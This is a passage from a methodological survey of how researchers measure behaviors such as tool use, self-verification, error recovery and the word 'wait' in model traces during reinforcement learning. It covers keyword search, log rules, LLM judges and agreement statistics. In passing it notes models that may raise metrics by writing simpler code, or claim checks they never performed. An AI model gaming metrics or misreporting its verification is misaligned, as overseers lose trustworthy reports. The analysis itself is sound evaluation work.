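A limit on calls or turns also affects which rollouts succeed. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on long business tasks, reports 65 successes in 150 runs without a limit. Only 40 of those runs would have succeeded under a limit of twice the calls in a reference solution, and only 1 under a limit of 1.2 times. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares four methods of training the same 8-billion-parameter model, all with a limit of 32 search turns. Two of the methods led to about eight searches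 per question and the other two to about four. Three of the methods scored about 5% higher when training and testing allowed only four turns instead of 32.

A call's relative position depends on response length as well as on where the call starts. A first call at token 3,000 has a position of 0.30 in a response of 10,000 tokens and 0.50 in one of 6,000, so it seems to come later in the shorter response. In ReTool, responses shrank by this much, but the relative position of code still moved earlier. Code must therefore have started more than 40% sooner in tokens, at least for a response of average length, so the shorter responses cannot explain the shift.

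More frequent calls could explain the shift toward earlier calls, however, if the measure uses the first call in each response. When *k* calls fall at random points in a response, the first comes on average 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through, which is 0.50 for one call and 0.25 for three. Feng and colleagues interpret the shift as the model learning when to use the tool, but that interpretation would require evidence that its early calls work better than late ones.

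The execution pass rate has similar problems, since a model can raise it by writing simpler programs. In one ToRL run, Li and colleagues deducted reward for code that failed to run. Accuracy did not improve, and they suspect that the model had started writing overly simple code. The pass rate also depends on the interpreter, because a program that uses a variable from an earlier program will crash unless the interpreter keeps its memory between calls.

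### More actions in fewer turns

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *CUA-GYM* that tool calls per turn rose during training, although they did not reward this directly. They trained models to operate a computer from screenshots, using actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. Each action counts as one tool call. The model can take several actions in one turn, and it sees a new screenshot after each turn.

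Before reinforcement learning, the smaller of the two models made about one call per turn. During training this rose to between 1.4 and 1.9, and rollouts took 33–45% fewer turns at a similar success rate. The total number of calls may hardly have changed. For example, a rollout of 20 turns with one call each has the same total as a rollout of 12 turns averaging 1.67 calls, which is 40% shorter. Depending on how the published ranges pair up, total calls could have fallen by as much as 23% or risen by as much as 27%. The model may therefore be doing the same work in larger batches, which saves time but does not show that it found a shorter way to do the task.

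Wang and colleagues counted 22,361 turns in 1,105 rollouts of the larger model. About 70% of the turns had one call and 27% had two. The most common batch by far was typing text and then pressing a key, and the next most common was moving the mouse and then scrolling. These two made up about three quarters of all batches. The counts support the claim that the model batches predictable actions, but the typical batch is simpler than the paper's example of three clicks in a row through the menus File, Export and PDF. None of the twelve most frequent batches in the paper's table contains two clicks, and 91% of ordinary left clicks were alone in their turn.

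Wang and colleagues attribute the batching to the limit on turns. A rollout that runs out of turns fails, so a model that fits more actions into each turn earns more reward. But the limit was 100 turns, and the rollouts they analyzed averaged about 20. Unless training rollouts were much longer, the limit would have affected only a minority of them. Repeating the training with a looser limit would test the explanation. It would also help to know how often the starting model batched its actions, because it could have batched occasionally and still averaged about one call per turn.

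### Behaviors defined by rules over logs

Researchers can also use logs to count more complex behaviors. For example, a rule can count a self-check whenever the model changes a file and then reads it back. This is firmer evidence than the model's text, because the log records a read only if it happened, whereas the model can write "I have verified the file" without opening it. Two researchers who apply the same rule to the same log will also get the same count.

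Yu and colleagues used such rules to compare an agent before and after reinforcement learning, with 100 rollouts from each checkpoint on everyday office tasks such as reading email or updating a support ticket. In one harness, the share of calls that went to the general-purpose command line fell from 22.6% to 13.9%, and the share that went to tools built for a particular service rose by the same amount. The rollouts also became slightly shorter, so the model probably made fewer command-line calls, rather than just more calls to other tools.

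They scored five behaviors in a second harness. The scoring rules are precise, but each score can rise for reasons other than the behavior it is named after.

| Behavior | Rule | What else can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Format robustness | Share of rollouts that did not end because of a malformed tool call | Making fewer calls |
| Error recovery | Share of rollouts with a failed command that still solve the task | Solving more tasks in general |
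| Self-verification | Share of calls that change something and are followed by a read from the same service | Reads that the task requires anyway |
| Tool coverage | Share of rollouts that call every required service at least once, on tasks needing three or more | Calls whose results the model ignores |
| Step efficiency | Fewest steps in any successful run of a task, divided by the checkpoint's own steps, averaged over the tasks it solves | Solving a task that no other run solved, which scores 100% at any length |

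Yu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved self-verification, tool coverage and error recovery. The error recovery result is the hardest to interpret because recovery requires solving the task. The agent's overall success rate in the same harness rose from 21.1% to 32.5%, so its error recovery score would probably have risen even if it responded to errors exactly as before. They also call error recovery the weakest ability after training, but a low score is unsurprising when the agent solves only about a third of all tasks.

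A fairer test of recovery gives the models from before and after training the same errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) inserted a wrong action into rollouts and let both models continue from the same point. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the trained model succeeded in 51.3% of cases and the starting model in 38.6%. On programming tasks, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%. A general improvement in choosing actions does not explain this well, because at ordinary points in a rollout the trained model made the better choice less than half the time. These results are much stronger evidence of improved recovery than a success rate among rollouts that happened to contain an error.

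Even a perfect log cannot show that a call was useful. In the problem about multiples of 3 and 5, a program that returns the wrong answer 467 can run without an error. A program that recomputes a known result also runs but adds nothing. *Learning to Use Tools* concludes from a rise in executable calls per rollout that training encourages calls "when tool use is beneficial", but an average over all rollouts cannot show when the calls occurred or whether they helped. In *BizAgentBench*, one model averaged 216 calls per run and succeeded once in 150 runs. Two other models had equal success rates but averaged 118 and 191 calls.

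## Searching traces for keywords and patterns

Logs record a model's tool calls but not what it writes between them. To count behaviors such as doubt or rechecking, researchers often search that text for words that seem to express them. A search takes little compute and always gives the same result on the same text, so a team can run it on every checkpoint. But it can count words that appear without the behavior and miss behavior that occurs without those words.

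### From a word list to a curve

The procedure usually has four steps.

1. Choose the markers, which are words or phrases that count as signs of the behavior.
2. Find them in the model's own text, leaving out tool outputs and allowing for spelling variants such as "recheck" and "re-check".
3. Divide the count by the number of responses or by thousands of tokens, or record the share of responses with at least one match.
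4. Repeat this for each checkpoint and plot the results.

*SRPO* (Kuaishou Kwaipilot Team, 2025) is a typical case. The team applied a variant of GRPO to the base model Qwen2.5-32B, first on math problems and later on programming tasks as well. It then searched the responses for three groups of patterns:

- recheck, with words such as "recheck", "reevaluate" and "double check";
- hesitation, with "wait", "but", "maybe" and "aha";
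- explore, with phrases such as "another way", "but how" and "hold on".

The team called a response with any of these patterns an "aha response". These responses became more common during training, and the paper concludes that the model "develops 'self-verification' ability".

The counts do not support that conclusion. "But" and "maybe" are ordinary words, and a single "but" is enough to count a response as an aha response. Like R1-Zero's word counts, the measure also rises with length, and the paper reports that training on math made responses longer. R1-Zero's correct answers were eight times as long as its base model's. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also measured R1-Zero's wrong answers, which were longer still, averaging 8,206 characters. If a word occurred at random once per 5,000 characters in all of these answers, it would appear in about 12% of the base model's correct answers,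 63% of R1-Zero's correct answers and 81% of R1-Zero's wrong ones. A researcher could conclude that training taught the model to reflect and that it reflects most when it is wrong, even though the word is equally frequent in all three groups.

The same caution applies to *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (2025). It tracks 15 words, including "yet", and reports what share of correct responses and what share of incorrect responses contain at least one of them.

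A rate per 1,000 tokens avoids this problem, but it rises when responses get shorter, even if the keyword count stays the same. In ReTool, the model moved its arithmetic into short programs and its responses shrank from 10,000 tokens to 6,000. If each response contained three "waits" before and after that change, the rate would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. In tool-use traces, the token count should also exclude tool outputs, or a few long search results will make the model seem to reflect less.

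The choice of keywords matters even more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* left "wait" and "try again" off its list because they produced too many false matches. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched for 17 words and phrases, and "wait" alone made up about 97% of the matches in DeepSeek-R1 outputs, so the first paper's list would have missed nearly all of them.

Model families also use different words when they reflect. The Qwen2.5 models often wrote "re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "verify again", the DeepSeek models never did, and the Llama models preferred "think again". A short keyword list can therefore make one family look more reflective than another because of its vocabulary. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), by contrast, concluded that its list captures "universal reflection behaviors", because the most frequent reflection keywords of three other models largely overlapped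 with it. But the three models' lists all contain "but", "maybe" and "check", which are common in almost any English text about solving a problem.

### False matches and missed corrections

Precision and recall describe the errors of a search. Precision is the share of matches that are real instances of the behavior, and recall is the share of real instances that the search finds.

Suppose a model writes 20 responses to a problem about a queue and corrects itself in eight of them. A search for "wait" matches ten responses. The word introduces a correction in five of them, and in the other five the model is restating the problem, as in "Customers wait 6 minutes on average." The search misses three corrections made without the word, such as "14 × 6 = 74. 14 × 6 = 84, so the total is 84." Precision is 5/10, or 50%, and recall is 5/8, or 62.5%.

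Now suppose that at a later checkpoint the model still corrects itself in eight responses but announces every correction with "wait". The search matches 13 responses, so the curve rises by 30% although the model corrects itself no more often. In general,

matches = real instances × recall / precision,

and a curve of matches follows the behavior only if the ratio of recall to precision stays the same during training.

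The accuracy of a keyword search can change when a model's behavior changes. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues used a search for "wait" to find backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another. They compared the results with GPT-4o's sentence-by-sentence labels on 300 questions about logic, geometry and probability. Against those labels, the search had 63% precision and 65% recall, so the number of matches was about right, although many were the wrong sentences. The researchers then altered the model's internal activations to make it backtrack more. At the strongest setting, precision fell to 48% while recall was 63%, and the search found 32% more sentences than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's labels were also imperfect, since the researchers accepted about 83% of the matches as real backtracking when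 they read them themselves.

Longer phrases can also mislead. In one response in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the model looks for a multiple of 23 by trying values of *k* in order, and describes its plan as "increase k and check again". The phrase "check again" is on the paper's carefully chosen list, but the model isn't reconsidering anything.

### Patterns in tool traces

Researchers can also search tool-use traces for events. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the word "python" became more frequent between two stages of training, and takes this to mean that the model checked its results with code more often. But "python" usually just labels a block of code, which may produce an answer rather than check one.

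A program in the text may also never have run. *SRPO* shows a response in which the model solves a math problem in words and then writes a program to verify the solution, and cites this as evidence that the model has learned to use tools. In the training the paper describes, programs run only to test solutions to programming tasks. The program in the math response therefore probably returned nothing to the model and could not have caught a mistake.

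A popular pattern for detecting error recovery is an error followed by another call. The invented rollout about multiples of 3 and 5 matches it because the model sends a repaired program after a syntax error. The rollout would also match if the model had sent the same broken program again. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) explains that whether another call is sensible depends on the error. The last column of the table shows what the pattern would count.

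| Error | Right next action | What "error, then another call" counts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, such as an unavailable service | Repeat the same call, if repeating it is safe | The right repeat, but also a needless change |
| Fixable, such as an empty argument | Call again with a corrected value | The correction, but also a blind retry |
| Unrecoverable, such as a denied permission | Stop and tell the user | Only wrong actions |

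For the third kind of error, a model that learns to respond correctly will match the pattern less often. Comparing the arguments of the two calls would separate corrections from exact repeats, but an exact repeat is the right response to a temporary failure. Woo and colleagues also found that the same error text can lead to different next actions depending on where it appears in the conversation. Pattern counts from two checkpoints are therefore comparable only if the software presents errors to both in the same way.

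Blind retries are common enough to distort such a count. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) measured how often agents repeated a call with identical arguments while answering questions from databases and documents. Gemini-3-Flash repeated a call on 66.9% of the tasks when it chose one call at a time and the search tool returned only its top result, and on 13.9% when it planned the whole sequence of calls in advance.

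*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which deliberately made tools fail, counts the step after a failure as a retry if it calls the same tool, even if the arguments change. It separately flags three or more consecutive calls to a failing tool, and the longest such chain had 12 retries. If every match of "error, then another call" were counted, that rollout could add 12 to the total, while a rollout with a single successful repair would add 1.

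Many failed rollouts would also match the pattern. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools and found that in 48.6% of failed rollouts, the agents kept calling tools intensively after the first error but did not recover. A repeated call is even weaker evidence of recovery when no error was recorded. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office tasks, counts neighboring calls to the same tool with different arguments and warns that this is "not an error-recovery rate", because the agent may be reading the next page of results.

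A stricter pattern would require an error, then a call to the same tool with different arguments, then a result without an error. This would exclude most blind retries, but it would still count deleting the part of the program that failed as a repair, so someone has to read the code to catch those cases.

### Where "wait" comes from

In the most thorough keyword study, Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through 96 checkpoints of open models and compared 120 finished models, mostly on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They searched the plain text for every spelling instead of matching tokens, because models split "Wait," and "wait" into tokens differently. They counted "wait" as absent if it occurred fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

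Their main result comes from 18 zero-RL runs on nine base models that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs the final model still almost never wrote "wait". For example, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of that gain came from learning to handle a particular prompt, since the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 10.8%, 35.8% or 50.4% under the prompts and settings of three different projects. This affects the size of the gain but not the finding that "wait" stayed rare.

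The count includes only runs that passed a quality check. A model released by others had to reach at least half of its published accuracy and have fewer than 20% of its responses cut off by the length limit. Without this check, the result would be 22 of 23.

The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, over a hundred times as often. Most of these uses were real self-corrections at the start of a sentence. Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model had a latent tendency to write the word, perhaps from reasoning text in its pretraining data. They also trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO. Its rate of "wait" rose to 0.08 per 1,000 tokens at steps 100 and 200, above their threshold, and fell to 0.03 by step 400. This run counts as one of the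 17 because the rule applies only to the final model.

Models usually pick up the word "wait" from training data. Of 14 models that were fine-tuned on reasoning traces and whose base models didn't use "wait", 13 began using it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so a search for "wait" would have missed most of the hesitation in its traces.

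In OLMo-3, the word's rate rose about a hundredfold during mid-training. Human readers examined 27 occurrences from before this stage and 27 from after it, and found that the model was reconsidering something in 2 of the earlier ones and 15 of the later ones. The precision of the search therefore rose from about 7% to 56%, so the hundredfold increase in the word probably understates the increase in reconsideration. This evidence is observational, so it shows the training stage at which the word became more common but not which examples caused the increase.

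### Recipes that multiply or erase the word

The effect of reinforcement learning depends on the recipe when a model already writes "wait". The table shows five of the runs Kou and colleagues measured.

| Model before reinforcement learning | Recipe | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (no "wait") | Their GRPO | under 0.01 → 0 | 17% → 76% |
| OLMo-3 7B base | Released zero-RL | 4.9 → 12.4 | 52% → 85% |
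| MiMo-7B base | Released zero-RL | 4.95 → 6.62 | 66% → 76% |
| OLMo-3 7B after fine-tuning | Released reinforcement learning | 3.9 → 4.5 | 90% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after fine-tuning on 512 traces with "Wait," | Their GRPO | 7.52 → 0 | 41% → 78% |

They also trained the OLMo-3 base with their own GRPO recipe, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. After 400 steps, the rate of "wait" was 0.81 times the base model's, compared with 1.58 times at the same step in the released run. Training can therefore raise or lower the word's frequency from the same starting model. They did not determine which part of the recipe caused the difference.

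The last row of the table comes from an experiment by Kou and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model that didn't use "wait" to start using it, then tested whether reinforcement learning would amplify the word, as they predicted. Instead the word disappeared, occurring zero times in about 3 million tokens. The limit of 3,072 tokens had cut off nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses, which earned no reward, so training might have removed "wait" just by favoring short responses. The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses. The word still fell to 0.0003 times its earlier rate, which makes length an unlikely explanation.

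The size of an increase also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 1.0, the final OLMo-3 zero-RL checkpoint wrote "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens and its base model 4.9 times, a 2.5-fold increase. At temperature 0.6, the rates were 76.5 and 5.1, a 15-fold increase. Repetitive loops may account for many of the extra "waits" at the lower temperature, where 29.1% of the trained model's responses hit the length limit. The increase also varies with the prompt. The rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 0.03 to 0.22 on science questions from MMLU-Pro, where the prompt included worked examples.

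Besides frequency, Kou and colleagues computed indices of the word's position, form and usage. They borrowed the idea from research in historical linguistics on how words wear down as they become grammatical markers, as "going to" did in English.

| Index | Definition | OLMo-3 base → final zero-RL checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Share of occurrences that open a sentence | 89.6% → 89.4% |
| Form | Share written exactly "Wait," | 88.9% → 37.5% |
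| Chains | Share that continue a repetition such as "Wait, wait" | 11.8% → 21.3% |
| Sentence length | Average words in a sentence that opens with the marker | 11.8 → 6.1 |
| Usage | Difference between the contexts of the word and those in the base model (0 = identical) | 0.05, against 0.002 expected from noise |

The index of form shows why spelling variants matter. The exact string "Wait," made up 88.9% of the word's occurrences in the base model and 37.5% in the final one, so its rate was 4.9 × 0.889 = 4.4 in the base model and 12.4 × 0.375 = 4.7 in the final one. A search for this string alone would find almost no change, although the word became two and a half times as frequent.

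The new uses may also differ in function. On one problem that both models solved, the base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", which questions a result, while the final model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1," which restates a known fact. These are single examples, but they fit the shift in usage.

### Testing whether "wait" signals an error

A rise in "wait" could mean that the model detects more errors or that it produces the word more often whether or not there is an error. To separate these explanations, Kou and colleagues wrote two versions of the beginning of a solution, one with only correct steps and one with an added arithmetic error. The model continued both, and the researchers recorded whether a marker such as "wait" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate is the share of continuations of the version with the error that had a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the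 correct version.

They summarized the two rates with measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the word separates errors from correct steps, and is 0 if the word is equally likely after both. The criterion, *c*, measures the model's overall tendency to use the word, and is lower when that tendency is stronger.

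For "wait" alone, the OLMo-3 base had a hit rate of 47.1% and a false-alarm rate of 19.9%. The corresponding positions are −0.073 and −0.845, so

*d*′ = −0.073 + 0.845 = 0.77 and *c* = −½(−0.073 − 0.845) = 0.46.

After zero-RL, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%, with positions of 0.634 and −0.662. This gives

*d*′ = 0.634 + 0.662 = 1.30 and *c* = −½(0.634 − 0.662) = 0.01.

The paper reports 1.29 for the last *d*′, and rounding and a minor statistical correction could explain the small difference. When the researchers counted any revision marker, such as "hmm" or "actually", *d*′ again rose, from 0.57 to 1.09, and *c* again fell, from 0.11 to −0.24.

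This is better evidence of a real change than any word count. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection to errors as it became more common, but the connection grew stronger. The trained model is described as a more "liberal" alarm because *c* fell, but most of that fall comes from the hit rate, which rose by 27 points, while the false-alarm rate rose by less than 6.

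Even so, a single "wait" in an ordinary trace is weak evidence of an error. Half of the solutions in the test contained an error. If only one step in ten were wrong and the rates stayed the same, 21% of the base model's "waits" and 24% of the trained model's would follow an error.

The test also doesn't show whether the model fixes the error after noticing it, or whether the word itself causes a revision. To study the second question, the researchers inserted "Wait," after correct steps and looked for revisions in the continuation. One of their detectors was a rule that searched for a changed value, and another language model confirmed only five of the 50 matches it checked (10% precision). The experiment was inconclusive.

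The findings may not carry over to tool use. All the reinforcement learning used outcome rewards and English math problems, on models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the injected errors were arithmetic mistakes rather than failed calls or misleading search results. Each released series also comes from a single training run, so the reported uncertainty covers the sampling of responses but not variation between training runs. In OLMo-3, the increase in sensitivity was specific to the zero-RL run. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, *d*′ for any marker went from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7B model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32B model, and these changes are too small to show a clear trend.

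## Labelling behaviors with a language model

Because keyword searches depend heavily on wording, many researchers instead use a language model, called a judge, to read each passage and label the behaviors in it. A judge can recognize a check however it is worded and can get through far more traces than people have time to read. But it makes mistakes, and its error rate can change as training changes the traces.

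### From a codebook to a curve

A full pipeline has five steps.

1. Write a codebook, a list of labels with a definition and examples for each.
2. Choose the unit that gets a label: a whole trace, a single step or a single tool call.
3. Give the judge the codebook and a trace, and ask for labels in a fixed format.
4. Have people label a sample without seeing the judge's answers, and compare the two.
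5. Run the judge on traces from every checkpoint and plot the share of units with each label.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over the first four steps in *BIASTRACE*, although their traces concern social stereotypes, not tool use. They label reasoning as "overthinking" if, for example, it returns to the same answer options more than three times, a threshold they chose to make labeling more consistent. Two of them labeled 12 pilot traces, disagreed often on several labels, rewrote the instructions and then agreed almost perfectly on the same 12. That agreement is weak evidence about new traces, because those 12 had prompted the rewriting. The two then independently labeled 100 traces, which the team used to compare judge models and prompts. The prompts with the most detailed examples worked best.

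The measured frequency of a behavior depends on the unit being labelled. The invented rollout about multiples of 3 and 5 contains one check, so verification occurs in 100% of rollouts, 25% of turns or 33% of tool calls. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) split traces into sentences, had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the sentences in which the model backtracks, and reported the number per trace. Studies of training more often label whole responses, which takes less work but makes the result depend on response length.

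### Four behaviors in a number puzzle

The most widely reused codebook comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which investigated why Qwen2.5-3B gained much more from reinforcement learning than another small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Both models trained for 250 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to search the traces for four behaviors.

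| Behavior | Definition | Example phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking intermediate results systematically | "Let's verify this result by..." |
| Backtracking | Explicitly changing the approach after finding an error | "This approach won't work because..." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into manageable steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the desired result | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." |

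Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Verification and backtracking became more common in Qwen as its accuracy rose, and stayed rare in Llama. But the base Qwen model already showed all four behaviors more often than the base Llama model, so training amplified them.

Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces that another model had written to contain these behaviors. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of similar length did not help. These results don't depend on the judge's accuracy, because the researchers put the behaviors into the training data themselves. They also report, relying on the judge, that reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two behaviors.

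The paper also reports a change in how Qwen checked its attempts. Early in training, Qwen commented on them in words, such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations without comment until it found the right one. A judge that looks for phrases like those in the codebook may find the early checks and miss the later ones. The measured rate of verification would then fall even if Qwen still tested every candidate.

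### The same scheme across ten models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) adapts the codebook to follow ten base models through zero-RL on math problems. It replaces backward chaining, which does not suit the task, with enumeration, working through all the possible cases. GPT-4o labels responses to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and the paper plots the share that contain each behavior.

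In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50%, which the paper calls the emergence of reflection "from scratch". In DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, verification and enumeration became three to four times as common. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed the behaviors from the start and changed little.

As with R1-Zero's word counts, longer responses could account for some of these increases. DeepSeek-Math-7B's average response grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200. If any 300-token passage has a 10% chance of containing a check, both before and after training, this growth would raise the share of responses with at least one check from 10% to 34%. Length cannot explain the result for Mistral-Small-24B in the same way. If 1% of its responses contained a check at first, the responses would have to become about 70 times as long for the share to reach 50%.

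Another concern is that the judge's prompt instructs GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors" and encourages it to report others that are not on the list. GPT-4o will therefore probably label doubtful cases as beneficial behaviors, and long responses contain more such cases. The prompt does require an example from the trace for every label, so readers can check each one.

On DeepSeek-Math-7B, Zeng and colleagues compared the judge with a search for seven keywords, including "wait" and "recheck". The keywords stayed rare while the judge's labels became more frequent. When the researchers read the labeled passages, they found many checks that used none of the keywords. In one, the model recalculated a dot product before using it to find an angle. These examples are good evidence that the keyword search missed real behavior, but the comparison doesn't include an error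 rate for the judge. The judge also counted unannounced recalculation as "verification", whereas the example phrase in the original codebook announces a check, so verification rates from the two studies may not measure the same thing.

### Labels for tool use

A tool log records that a model ran two programs, but not whether the second was meant to check the first. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge to identify such patterns. They applied zero-RL to Qwen2.5 base models that could run code over several turns, then compared their 32-billion-parameter model with ReTool, which had a cold start. The judge labeled responses from both models and could give a response several labels.

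| Pattern | Meaning | ReTool | SimpleTIR-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross verification | Different programs check the same result | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Progressive reasoning | A later program builds on an earlier result | 18.9% | 46.5% |
| Error correction | A program fails and the model tries again | 25.8% | 38.0% |

Xue and colleagues conclude that zero-RL preserves more diverse reasoning than a cold start does. But the two models also differ in their training data, prompts and turn limits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cold start. It also covers only finished models, so it cannot show what either learned during training. Xue and colleagues describe the patterns as acquired in pretraining and then strengthened by reinforcement learning.

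The judge saw only responses with a correct final answer, so the percentages cannot show whether any pattern helps. If 86% of a model's correct responses contain cross verification, for example, the pattern is associated with success only if less than 86% of its wrong responses contain it.

| Wrong responses with cross verification | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 30% |
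| 86% | 60% | 60% |
| 95% | 58% | 81% |

All three cases fit the published 86.0%. Even complete data would show only an association.

SimpleTIR-32B's higher rate of error correction could also mean that its programs fail more often, since a model can correct a failed program only if it first writes one. One could check this by counting, in the execution logs, how many responses contained a failed program and how many of those then contained a working one.

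Feng and colleagues labelled a smaller unit for ReTool, the individual program. They had Doubao-1.5-pro name each program's main purpose from its context, kept the purposes that occurred more than once, and drew word clouds of them for ReTool's model before and after reinforcement learning. Calculation and verification were the most common purposes. The later cloud contained a wider range of purposes, which they interpret as a sign that the model had learned to choose tools adaptively.

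However, the later model also wrote about five times as many correct programs. If the judge labeled 1,000 programs from before training and 5,000 from after it, a purpose that accounts for one program in a thousand would have a 26% chance of occurring more than once in the first sample and 96% in the second. The later cloud would look more diverse even if the mix of purposes had stayed the same. Sampling the same number of programs from each checkpoint would avoid this. Kou and colleagues used the same number of occurrences at every checkpoint when they measured the variety of words that open a revision.

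### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement between a judge and a person can be high for an uninteresting reason. If only 10% of responses contain a check, a judge that never reports one will agree with a careful reader 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two labelers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share they would be expected to agree on if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

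Suppose a person and a judge both label 1,000 responses.

| | Person: check | Person: no check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: check | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Judge: no check | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 935 responses, so *p*ₒ = 0.935. By chance, both would report a check in 0.125 × 0.1 = 1.25% of cases and both would report none in 0.875 × 0.9 = 78.75%, so *p*ₑ = 0.80. Kappa is therefore 0.135/0.20, or about 0.68.

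Correcting for chance agreement can change whether a label looks reliable. In Ramineni and colleagues' work, the judge matched the human labels for "unresolved" reasoning 77% of the time, but kappa was only 0.07. For four other labels, including overthinking, kappa was between 0.64 and 0.84, which reasonably supports using the judge on similar traces. These figures may be slightly too high because they include traces the team used in choosing the judge and its prompt.

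Kappa also tends to be low when a behavior is rare. In one audit by Kou and colleagues, a judge had a kappa of 0.19, while Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that is less sensitive to rarity, was 0.79. In a second audit, where revisions were common, the same judge had a kappa of 0.30 and an AC1 of 0.34. Rarity does not explain the poor agreement there, since the judge found only 26.8% of the revisions. A kappa measured on one sample may therefore not carry over to another.

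### Errors that change during training

Two error rates determine what a judge reports. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real instances that it finds (the recall of a keyword search). The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of units without the behavior that it labels anyway. If the true rate of the behavior is *p*, the measured rate is

*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

In the example above, the true rate *p* is 10%, the sensitivity *s* is 0.8 and the false-positive rate *f* is 5%, so the measured rate is 12.5%. Now suppose that training teaches the model to write "let me check" without checking anything. The true rate and sensitivity stay the same, but the false-positive rate rises to 20%. The measured rate becomes 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, or 26%, so the curve shows checking more than doubling.

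A typical validation might not reveal that most of the judge's errors are at the later checkpoint and are in the same direction. If a researcher pools equal numbers of responses from the two checkpoints, the judge agrees with the human labels 87% of the time and kappa is 0.48. If the researcher samples only from the first checkpoint, kappa is 0.68.

When the error rates are known, rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

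*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The corrected rate is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 10% at the first checkpoint and (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.8 − 0.20) = 10% at the second, so the apparent increase disappears. The correction has to use each checkpoint's own error rates. Applying the first checkpoint's error rates to the second gives (0.26 − 0.05)/0.75 = 28%, which is further from the true 10% than the uncorrected 26%.

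Constant errors distort a measured trend much less than changing ones. If a judge labels a constant fraction *s* of real instances and a constant fraction *f* of other units, the measured change equals the true change times (*s* − *f*). As long as *s* is greater than *f*, the curve is too flat but moves in the right direction, so a trend can reverse only if the error rates change.

### A judge that reversed the trend

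Kou and colleagues found a real case when they checked the labels behind part of their study of "wait". Their main judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether each sentence revised something written earlier. Over the zero-RL run of OLMo-3, the rate of sentences labelled as revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100. If those labels were right, OLMo-3 was correcting itself less while writing "wait" more.

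For the audit, the researchers drew 60 sentences from the base model and from step 1,900, sampling separately by whether a sentence contained a marker and whether a rule had flagged it as a revision. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed each sentence and agreed on a label, without seeing suggested answers. The researchers then weighted the sentences to estimate the rate at each checkpoint.

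| Labels from | Kappa against the annotators | Base model | Step 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | – | 1.3% | 15.9% |
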